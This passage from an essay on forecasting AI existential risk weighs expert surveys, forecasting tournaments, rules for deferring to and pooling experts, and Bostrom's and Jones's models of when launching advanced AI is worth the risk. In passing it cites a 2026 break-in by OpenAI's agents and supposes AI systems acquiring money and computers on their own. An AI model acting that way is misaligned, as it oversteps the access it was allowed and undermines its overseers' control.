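Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, suggests that full automation takes longer because businesses also have to adopt the machines. But the definition of full automation covers only whether people could build them.

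Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should have had nearly the same opinions, and the gap must come mostly from how it worded the questions. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a computer passing tests, while "any occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a plumber.

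For the woman of 40, the 56-year difference determines whether the technology arrives during her life or after it. In 2098 she would be 112, more than 30 years past the end of her baseline lifespan. If the later date is right, most of her expected-welfare sum concerns a technology she will never see.

Newspapers usually report the earlier date, the one for HLMI. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline forecast was "biasedly not including data" from the automation question. Even the HLMI date depends on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of HLMI will reach 50%, and others for the chance of HLMI by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes shift the date by 10 to 15 years. The date also depends on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent supplies only a few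 pairs of years and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to them and then decide how to combine thousands of curves, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

Questions about welfare leave even more to the respondent's interpretation. HLMI has a definition, even if people read it differently, but nobody has specified how good the future must be to count as "extremely good". Respondents have also sometimes given different answers to similar questions for no obvious reason. For example, the median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in the 2019 survey that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, and 5% again in 2022.

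Grace points out that the answers about extinction were fairly stable when AI Impacts changed the wording. In 2023 it used four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four versions mention human extinction and ask for a percentage, so they resemble each other more than the questions about tasks and occupations do.

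Karger and others made a bigger change to the form of the question in an experiment. They first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to estimate the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

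Grace doubts that this undermines her results. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the rest. These are good reasons to think that people who answer "5%" don't mean a tiny number. But some people may have no settled number in mind and give whatever seems reasonable in the format they are given.

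### The forecasting tournament

Researchers spend about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) worked on similar questions for four months. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them over four stages, and the institute gave prizes for explanations that helped others predict better. AI experts and superforecasters still ended up far apart on the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 3% and 0.38% respectively.

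By the middle of 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including some on renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. So their accuracy gives the woman no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse. Before the results came in, she might have trusted the superforecasters more because of their record, but that was mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

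On AI alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the advances in AI that later happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. These averages leave out predicted advances that didn't happen, so they make cautious forecasters look worse than they should. A person who correctly gives a 10% chance to each of ten events will seem badly wrong if we look only at the one that occurs. Someone who expected every advance would have scored best, but the comparison between the groups is still informative.

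Other evidence also suggests that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters had expected. The AI Impacts date for HLMI came 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, and each new survey gave an earlier date than the last. If researchers had been right on average, some of those revisions should have moved the date later.

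The woman should therefore expect advanced AI somewhat earlier than the median forecaster does. It is less clear that she should raise her estimate of the danger. Faster progress leaves developers less time to solve alignment, but it also brings forward any medical benefits, and forecasters who are wrong about the date can still be right about what happens afterwards.

The tournament also showed that people can give inconsistent forecasts even after months of practice. In a survey afterwards, the institute defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070. When the institute asked about the same growth without mentioning AI, the median was lower, at 3%, even though the deadline was 30 years later, in 2100. The experts' medians were further apart, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.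 The participants evidently responded to the term "transformative AI" rather than to its definition.

### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. It brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for what it called an adversarial collaboration. The institute reports that the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics. The two groups looked together for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs.

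A crux can change both sides' forecasts without bringing them closer together. Suppose AI systems start to acquire money and computers on their own, and this raises the concerned forecaster's estimate from 20% to 32% and the sceptic's from 0.12% to 0.3%. The sceptic's estimate has more than doubled, but the gap between the two has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 32.

Neither the sceptics nor the concerned participants changed their views much. In Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), Matthews argues that a lack of information can't explain the disagreement, because the participants had spent the project absorbing new information and each other's arguments. They disagreed mainly about the longer-term future of AI and about who has to prove their case. Sceptics see the end of humanity as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, while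 those who are concerned may think that building minds more capable than our own is dangerous unless someone shows it is safe.

The size of the gap helps explain why arguments didn't close it. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To move from one to the other, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Earlier, the woman treated the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents as 1.5 times as likely if alignment will fail as if it won't. It would take about 13 independent incidents of that strength to bring a sceptic to the concerned group's initial estimate.

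*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, examines the limits of adversarial collaboration. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most experts would respond. People who have taken a public position may also be harder to persuade than those who haven't.

An audience at Harvard was easier to persuade. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk there about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote together, compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a questionnaire before and after the event.

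The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and it moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. How much people already knew made a large difference. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

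The audience at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not typical. Their estimates were already far above those of AI researchers when they arrived, and some may have felt that they ought to be more worried after listening to Soares. An equally skilful sceptic might have moved the newcomers the other way. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's. So when the woman reads a probability from someone new to the subject, she may mostly be learning whom they heard last. Experts' estimates are steadier, but the adversarial collaboration shows that people can hold as steadily to 0.12% as to 20%, so steadiness doesn't show that an estimate is accurate.

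### Predictions that no survivor can check

We can check a weather forecaster's reliability by counting how often it rains when she says there is a 20% chance. We can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to record it. The sceptics gave humanity a 99.88% chance of surviving to 2100, and the concerned group gave it 80%. If humanity does survive, that will be only slight evidence for the sceptics' forecast, because survival is only about 1.25 times as likely under their forecast as under the concerned group's.

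This also makes it difficult to reward people for honest answers. Under ordinary scoring rules, a forecaster loses points for giving a high probability to something that doesn't happen. Nobody can collect points after extinction, so a forecaster who cares about the score should always say 0%. The tournament instead used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That removes the reason to say 0%, but it doesn't penalize a mistake that everyone makes.

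LEAP's question about the speed of AI progress has a similar design. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, but corrected its wording after readers pointed out that the 23% was a predicted share of the panel's votes, not a probability. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. Someone who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would call it rapid might give the same answer.

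The woman therefore can't use the 23% as her probability of rapid progress. The forecasts of life expectancy and life satisfaction don't have this problem, because they refer to published statistics. She could check some of them in 2040, although by then she will probably have made most of the decisions she wanted them for.

People will eventually be able to check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts yet by which to judge its methods. They also found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In 2026 Hinton, who is among the best-informed people in the world on AI, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia,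 *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

### Money and reputation

Many of the people who know most about AI have something to gain from what others believe about it. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, which gives them a reason to play down dangers that might lead to regulation. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. This is one person's account of private conversations, and he didn't name the executives.

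The incentive can also work in the opposite direction, because warning that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful. SMARTmania reports that when interviewers from Palisade Research raised the subject of marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Safety researchers depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and Soares had a book to sell at Harvard. A superforecaster who has publicly called the danger negligible also has a reputation to protect.

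Critics have asked whether AI Impacts produces the results its funders want. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias while trying to create it. Her reply is convincing about deliberate distortion but less convincing about the choice of questions, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to ask about it, even when they are honest.

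The woman can't correct for all this by adding or subtracting a few points, since she doesn't know which incentives are stronger. She can give more weight to people whose views lose them money or allies, such as an employee who wants their own company to stop or a safety researcher who thinks the risk is small. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence is hard even for them, because language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their report, which human researchers then checked and revised.

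## How to combine expert forecasts with one's own judgement

The woman of 40 has to rely on forecasts even though they are unreliable. AI Impacts points out that anyone who decides to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on a guess about the future. The rough guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The same goes for her choices about savings and children. She still has to decide which experts to ask, what to do when they disagree, and how much her own opinion should count.

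### Who is an expert on what

Her expected-welfare sum draws on several fields, and nobody is an expert on the combined result. Machine-learning researchers know what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, and alignment researchers study how the systems fail. Biogerontologists, who study the biology of aging, know most about how long people might live. Economists and psychologists have the best evidence on how income, work and companionship affect welfare.

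One solution is to take the estimate of each factor from the experts who study it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, notes that someone can reasonably treat a friend as an equal on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Likewise, Hinton is an authority on neural networks but not on human lifespans, and Mair is an authority on aging but not on whether AI will obey its developers. Asking each group only about its own subject also keeps one person's general pessimism or optimism from affecting every number in the sum.

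Multiplying the experts' averages can give the wrong answer because the factors depend on each other. Suppose strong and weak AI are equally likely. Strong AI brings a 35% risk of killing everyone but gives survivors 60 years, while weak AI brings a 1% risk and gives them 41. If AI researchers report the average risk, 18%, and biogerontologists report the average lifespan, 50.5 years, multiplying the chance of survival by the lifespan gives 41.4 expected years, which is better than a baseline of 40. But the expected years are 39 under strong AI and 40.6 under weak AI, for an average of 39.8, which is worse than the baseline. Multiplying the averages gives too high a figure because the longer lives come in the world where people are less likely to survive.

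Each field has also studied its factor under ordinary conditions. Mair knows what diet does to worms and mice, but has no special knowledge of what a superintelligence could do about aging. So it is probably best to ask every group about the same scenarios, as the LEAP survey does, and to multiply their estimates within each scenario before averaging across scenarios. This avoids the arithmetical error, but the experts would still have no experience of such scenarios.

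Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that his claims about when such AI will arrive, and how much it will matter, neither contradict an expert consensus nor have the support of one, because no field is devoted to studying them. He thinks it would be dangerous to ignore every claim that lacks a robust consensus. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and that rule would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. This argument is a good reason to take the forecasts seriously, but it doesn't support any particular number.

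### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

The past record may be the best of these, even for someone who can't follow the experts' reasoning. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone can check it now, but anyone there will be able to on the day. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something about them. Forecasts of AI capabilities can eventually be checked in the same way, and the experts did better on those than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts of extinction can never be checked this way, so a good record on capabilities is only indirect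 evidence about the danger.

Credentials are less useful for judging AI forecasters than for judging doctors. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts grant them to newcomers who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A medical degree is therefore evidence that doctors agree about a lot. Other scientists admire Hinton's work on neural networks, as his Nobel Prize shows, but they have no comparable body of agreed knowledge about how superintelligence would behave.

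Experts' interests can greatly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Checking experts' interests works best when only one side has something to gain, but in the dispute about AI, company employees, safety researchers and public sceptics all do.

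The remaining option is to assess the arguments. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle the issue themselves, since the experts' training gives them a significant edge. Goldman suggests a less direct method: checking whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while the other has no reply. Kraus found no clear explanation of why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sudden break between controllable and uncontrollable AI, which counts somewhat against them by this test. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show skill at debating.

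The woman can judge more for herself than this implies, because much of her calculation needs no technical training. She can check whether a survey question covers disempowerment as well as death, and whether an essay counts the same lost years twice. She also knows better than any researcher how much she would value another decade of life.

### How much her own view should count

Someone who defers completely to a forecaster may still need to depart from the forecaster's number if they know something the forecaster doesn't. In Elga's example, a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that someone has been seeding the clouds. The person who seeded them should adopt the probability that the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding.

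The woman is in a similar position with AI Impacts' latest survey, which predates the incidents of 2026. Suppose the researchers would have given the break-in by OpenAI's agents the same weight as she did, multiplying the odds of disaster by 1.5. An estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would then become odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. She shouldn't adjust forecasts made after the break-in, since those forecasters have already taken it into account.

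Complete deference is rarely sensible, as Elga says, because even a trusted forecaster could say something absurd. It is harder to know what to do when people who consider each other equally good judges disagree. Elga defends the equal weight view, on which each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. Suppose two friends watch a series of close horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them were 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, she would gradually become almost certain that she was the better judge, without ever learning who had won. Elga considers that absurd and concludes that she should have been only 50% confident each time.

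Elga's view also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself. The woman should ask how likely the adviser would be to be right if they disagreed, setting aside her own reasoning about the disputed question. Suppose she thinks researchers would be right in 80% of such disagreements, and she puts the chance that everyone dies at 40% while they put it at 10%. Elga's view doesn't in general reduce to averaging, but a weighted average is a simple approximation, and here it gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

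In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence itself. If two people who have seen the same evidence give a hypothesis 80% and 20%, then on this view both should move to 50%, even if the evidence clearly supports 20%. In another of his cases, the evidence supports only 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to settle on 80% when they meet. A close community of forecasters could make the same mistake by treating each other's errors as confirmation.

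Kelly holds that both the arguments and other people's opinions count. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues separately, each of whom tells her it is unsound. He thinks she should become less confident, even though she is right. The more people independently give an opinion, the less her own reading of the evidence matters. Elga agrees that the views of 99 independent equals should far outweigh one person's. Kelly and Elga therefore give nearly the same advice when there are many independent opinions. Many people have opinions about AI, but those opinions are not very independent, so the arguments still carry some weight.

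Elga's account may also explain why the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration stayed so far apart. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equal judge of abortion. Someone who expects AI training to produce dangerous goals may discount a sceptic in a similar way. A newcomer without settled opinions on the related questions has less reason to dismiss either side.

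Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that because some philosophers reject the equal weight view, anyone who follows it should become less confident in it. The woman can try several ways of combining the forecasts and see whether her conclusion changes, without waiting for philosophers to agree.

### Pooling four forecasts

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) describes the difficulty of saying exactly what equal weight means for degrees of belief, which also affects pooling. Suppose four experts put the chance that AI kills everyone at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 16.5%, but the median, halfway between the two middle forecasts, is 7.5%.

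A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds here are about 0.010, 0.053, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives 0.088, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. The table shows how the result of each rule changes when the forecasts change.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
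|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 16.5% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 16.3% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 99% | 28.8% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 50%, and three people who repeat the 50% | 30.9% | 50% | 19.9% |

The mean is correct if one of the four experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be the one who does. It also suits expected-value calculations, because expected years of life fall linearly as the risk rises. If survivors would live 45 years, the four forecasts imply 44.6, 42.8, 40.5 and 22.5 expected years. The average is 37.6, the same as the result from using the mean risk of 16.5%. Using the median risk gives 41.6, because the median doesn't account for how many fewer years people would expect to live if the most worried expert is right.

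Using the median makes sense if extreme forecasts are thought to be mostly mistakes or posturing. But the median does not depend on how extreme they are, so it stays at 7.5% whether the most worried expert says 50% or 99%. Someone who only doubts that expert can keep the mean and give that expert less weight. With a weight of 10% for the expert who says 50% and 30% for each of the others, the pooled forecast is 9.8%.

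The geometric mean of odds treats a forecast as a measure of evidence. Moving from 1% to 0.01% takes evidence that is about a hundred times more likely if the outcome won't happen than if it will, so a sceptic who makes that move lowers the pooled forecast from 8.1% to 2.7%. This is reasonable if the sceptic has such evidence. If 0.01% is just a way of saying "very unlikely", the rule gives one careless figure far too much influence. A single forecast of 0% would reduce the pooled forecast to zero. One advantage of the rule over the arithmetic mean is that, when all the experts update on the same new evidence in the same way, they get the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating.

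The mean of the experts' forecasts is usually the best starting point for estimating expected welfare, with less weight on forecasts we have independent reason to distrust. Giving a forecast less weight merely because it is high or low is harder to justify.

### Experts who share their sources

The last row of the table counts one opinion four times, and the median jumps from 7.5% to 50%. Goldman shows why repeated opinions add nothing. An expert's belief is evidence for a claim to the extent that the expert is more likely to hold it if it is true than if it is false. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

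P(expert believes the claim, if it is true) / P(expert believes the claim, if it is false)

When a second expert agrees, the novice multiplies this by a similar ratio, which compares how likely the second expert was to agree with the first if the claim is true and if it is false. If the two likelihoods are equal, the ratio is 1 and the evidence is no stronger than before. Even someone who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false claims. To add something, the second expert must have a separate source or check the first expert's reasons in a way that could have exposed an error.

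In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide evidence by choosing their leader well. If twenty engineers each test several advisers and all decide to trust the same one, their agreement is informative even though they now repeat whatever the adviser says. But the novice learns very little from their agreement if they all trust the adviser because of the same popular book.

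Real forecasts of AI risk are probably somewhere in between. The AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, so they may have been repeating a number they had heard. Sarma and colleagues add that advanced AI forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommend bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and others who might question the shared assumptions.

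Independence matters even when the experts agree. Suppose four people all say 10%. If they have read the same evidence, the combined forecast should be 10%, which all three rules give. If each started at 50% and found separate evidence that brought them down to 10%, the combined evidence is much stronger than any one person's, and the probability should be about 0.015%. If each started at 1% and found separate evidence that raised the figure to 10%, it should be over 99%. Surveys rarely ask what probability people started from, so the woman can't do this calculation for real researchers. Averaging is safer because it doesn't assume that their evidence is separate.

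### From the survey to a verdict

Someone with 40 years left, who would gain five from a successful launch, breaks even at a risk of death of 5/45, or about 11%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%. If both outcomes mean death for this person, launching adds half a year to their life expectancy at the median estimate and subtracts about three years at the mean. Whether launching benefits them therefore depends on whether the same survey responses are summarised by the median or the mean.

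The next table repeats the calculation for other gains. The last two columns show the change in expected years compared with never launching.

| Years gained after a success | Break-even risk | Change at 10% risk | Change at 18% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | −2.2 | −5.6 |
| 5 | 11.1% | +0.5 | −3.1 |
| 10 | 20% | +5 | +1 |
| 20 | 33.3% | +14 | +9.2 |
| 360 | 90% | +320 | +288 |

The choice between the median and the mean changes whether the launch is a good bet only if the gain is between about 4.4 and 8.8 years. The launch is a good bet on either figure above that range and a bad one below it. The LEAP forecasts implied a gain of roughly six years from rapid AI progress, so anyone who accepts them has good reason to care about how to weigh the experts. Someone who expects to gain centuries would reject the launch only if they trusted forecasters who put the risk above 90%, such as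 Yudkowsky.

But the six-year benefit comes from median forecasts of life expectancy, and using a median for the benefit but a mean for the risk is inconsistent. If success has a 99% chance of adding five years and a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life, survivors can expect 58.6 years on average, and the break-even risk rises from 11% to about 32%, well above both survey figures. None of the surveys measured the chance of such a long life.

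People who agree on the risk can also reach different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues describe a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against innovation differently. They advise decision-makers to choose in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. This is sensible for anyone whose sum is close to zero. With a gain of five years, for example, raising the risk estimate from 10% to the 14% suggested by the 2026 break-in would change the sign of the sum.

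### When some people survive badly

The survey question also covers disempowerment, so suppose instead that half of the reported probability is for death and half is for 40 more years under an AI that people don't control. The table shows expected quality-adjusted years if success gives 45 ordinary years. The baseline is still 40.

| Life for the disempowered | At the median of 10% | At the mean of 18% |
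|---|---|---|
| As good as now (weight 1) | 42.5 | 40.5 |
| Half as good (weight 0.5) | 41.5 | 38.7 |
| As bad as an ordinary life is good (weight −1) | 38.5 | 33.3 |

If disempowered people would live as well as they do now, launching is better whether we use the median or the mean. If their lives would be half as good, the answer again depends on which we use, and if their lives would be miserable, launching is worse using either.

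If survival can be bad, the choice of experts can also matter when the expected benefit is enormous. Suppose success brings 400 years of life, and the disempowered live equally long in a misery ten times as bad as ordinary life is good. The median then gives 160 quality-adjusted years, far above the baseline, while the mean gives −32. This assumption is extreme, since most forms of disempowerment would not be nearly so bad. If only a tenth of the disempowered lived in such misery and the rest lived at the zero point, the totals would be 340 and 292, both far above the baseline. To choose between these cases, the woman would need forecasts of how likely prolonged misery is, and the only figure she has for one person is Gooen's rough 0.16%.

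## Risk aversion, consent and the choice of when to proceed

Suppose the woman of 40 pools the forecasts and finds that AI slightly raises her expected years of life. She may still refuse the gamble, because few people judge risks to their own lives by the average. Bostrom imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles someone's remaining years and tails kills them at once. A person with 40 years left would have 40 on average whether they played or not. Bostrom thinks few people would play, perhaps even if the winner also got $10,000 or another year of life.

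### When later years count for less

Ten more years may matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of living T more years is proportional to T^(1 − γ). The number γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. If γ is 0, every year counts equally, as in all the earlier calculations. If γ is 0.5, a life four times as long is worth only twice as much. Immediate death has a value of zero, so launching is better than never launching if

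(1 − x) × 1,400^(1 − γ) > 40^(1 − γ)

which gives a break-even risk of

x = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ)

Bostrom takes low, medium and high values of γ (0.15, 0.26 and 0.35) from studies in health economics. The table shows the formula's results for these values and for a value that represents much greater risk aversion, with three possible lifespans after a successful launch.

| γ | 45 years | 60 years | 1,400 years |
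|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.15 | 9.5% | 29.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.26 | 8.3% | 25.9% | 92.8% |
| 0.35 | 7.4% | 23.2% | 90.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 29.9% |

Bostrom's medium value for risk aversion barely lowers the break-even risk for a life of 1,400 years, but it matters more when the gain is small. With five extra years, it lowers the break-even risk from 11.1% to 8.3%. The median of 10% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey lies between these two figures.

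The medium γ of 0.26 may also be too low. Someone with that γ would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, and many people who refuse the coin flip would presumably refuse that too. The woman can estimate her own γ by asking what risk she would take for a doubling. If her limit is 10%, her γ is about 0.85, and she should accept a risk of up to 42% for 1,400 years. If her limit is 5%, she should accept up to 23%. At a γ of 1 or more, no lifespan would justify any risk of immediate death, which is too cautious because people accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road. But applying a γ from ordinary lifespans to 1,400 years is a guess, since nobody has lived long enough to say what a thousandth year is worth.

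### How much risk is worth taking for wealth

Extra money loses its value faster than extra years of life do. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working version of his 2024 article, Jones (2023) imagined a planner who can run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has an assumed 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones's γ applies to consumption, whereas Bostrom's applies to years of life. When Jones's γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is 2 or 3, welfare has a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

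The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point 10% yearly growth only just makes up for a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer. With a γ of 1, it reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. With a γ of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the limit would be five. The US ratio is already higher than that, so the planner would never switch the AI on.

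Jones's second model, like Bostrom's, has a single risk at launch. The table gives the largest risk the planner would accept for each of three kinds of benefit.

| γ for consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 3, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 2.6%, but halving the death rate raises the limit to 26.5%. Nearly all of the 26.5% comes from the extra years of life. Halving a death rate of 1% raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which Jones's discounting of the future reduces to 50 and 66.7 years. Fifty is 25% less than 66.7, so a 25% risk cancels out the gain. Jones gives each discounted year equal weight, and applying Bostrom's γ of 0.26 to those years instead would lower the 25% to 19%.

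*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same sensitivity to γ in a model where the danger grows with the economy. When γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, no matter how fast the economy grows.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found that each doubling of income brings roughly the same improvement in happiness, which seems to favor a γ of 1, but the improvement was tiny. At their rate, a 55-fold rise in income would add about seven points out of 100, whereas in Jones's version it makes a year of life two thirds more valuable. The woman therefore has little reason to accept a 33% risk for money, even if her γ is exactly 1, though a longer life would be a much better reason to take a risk.

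### How long to wait

Someone who refuses the gamble today may be able to take it later at better odds. Bostrom's next model allows a launch at any time t, while safety work steadily reduces the risk. It keeps the go/no-go model's hazard rates, m0 = 0.025 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a success, and adds two inputs:

- p0 is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year.

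The expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−r t))/m1

The first term counts the ordinary years that people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance of surviving it and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

A result of zero or less means launching at once.

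The formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). After that, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches it in about eight months, and one that starts at 50% reaches it in about nine years.

The best wait is shorter when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the risk halved every year, a starting risk of 50% would justify waiting only about four years, because most of the improvement would come quickly. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, launching immediately would be best at any risk below 69%, so a 50% risk would not justify waiting. With no progress, that threshold is 97%, as in the go/no-go model, so launching immediately is best in the model even at a 95% risk, a conclusion Haggstrom finds abhorrent.

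Each row of the next table changes one or two assumptions and keeps the 10% yearly fall in risk. The first three rows follow from Bostrom's formulas and inputs, and the last two use his basic formula with different numbers.

| Assumptions | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
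| Discounting, and life twice as good after a success | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| Death rate of 0.8% a year before the launch | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| Success brings 46 years, not 1,400 | 2.5% | 19.7 years | 28.4 years |

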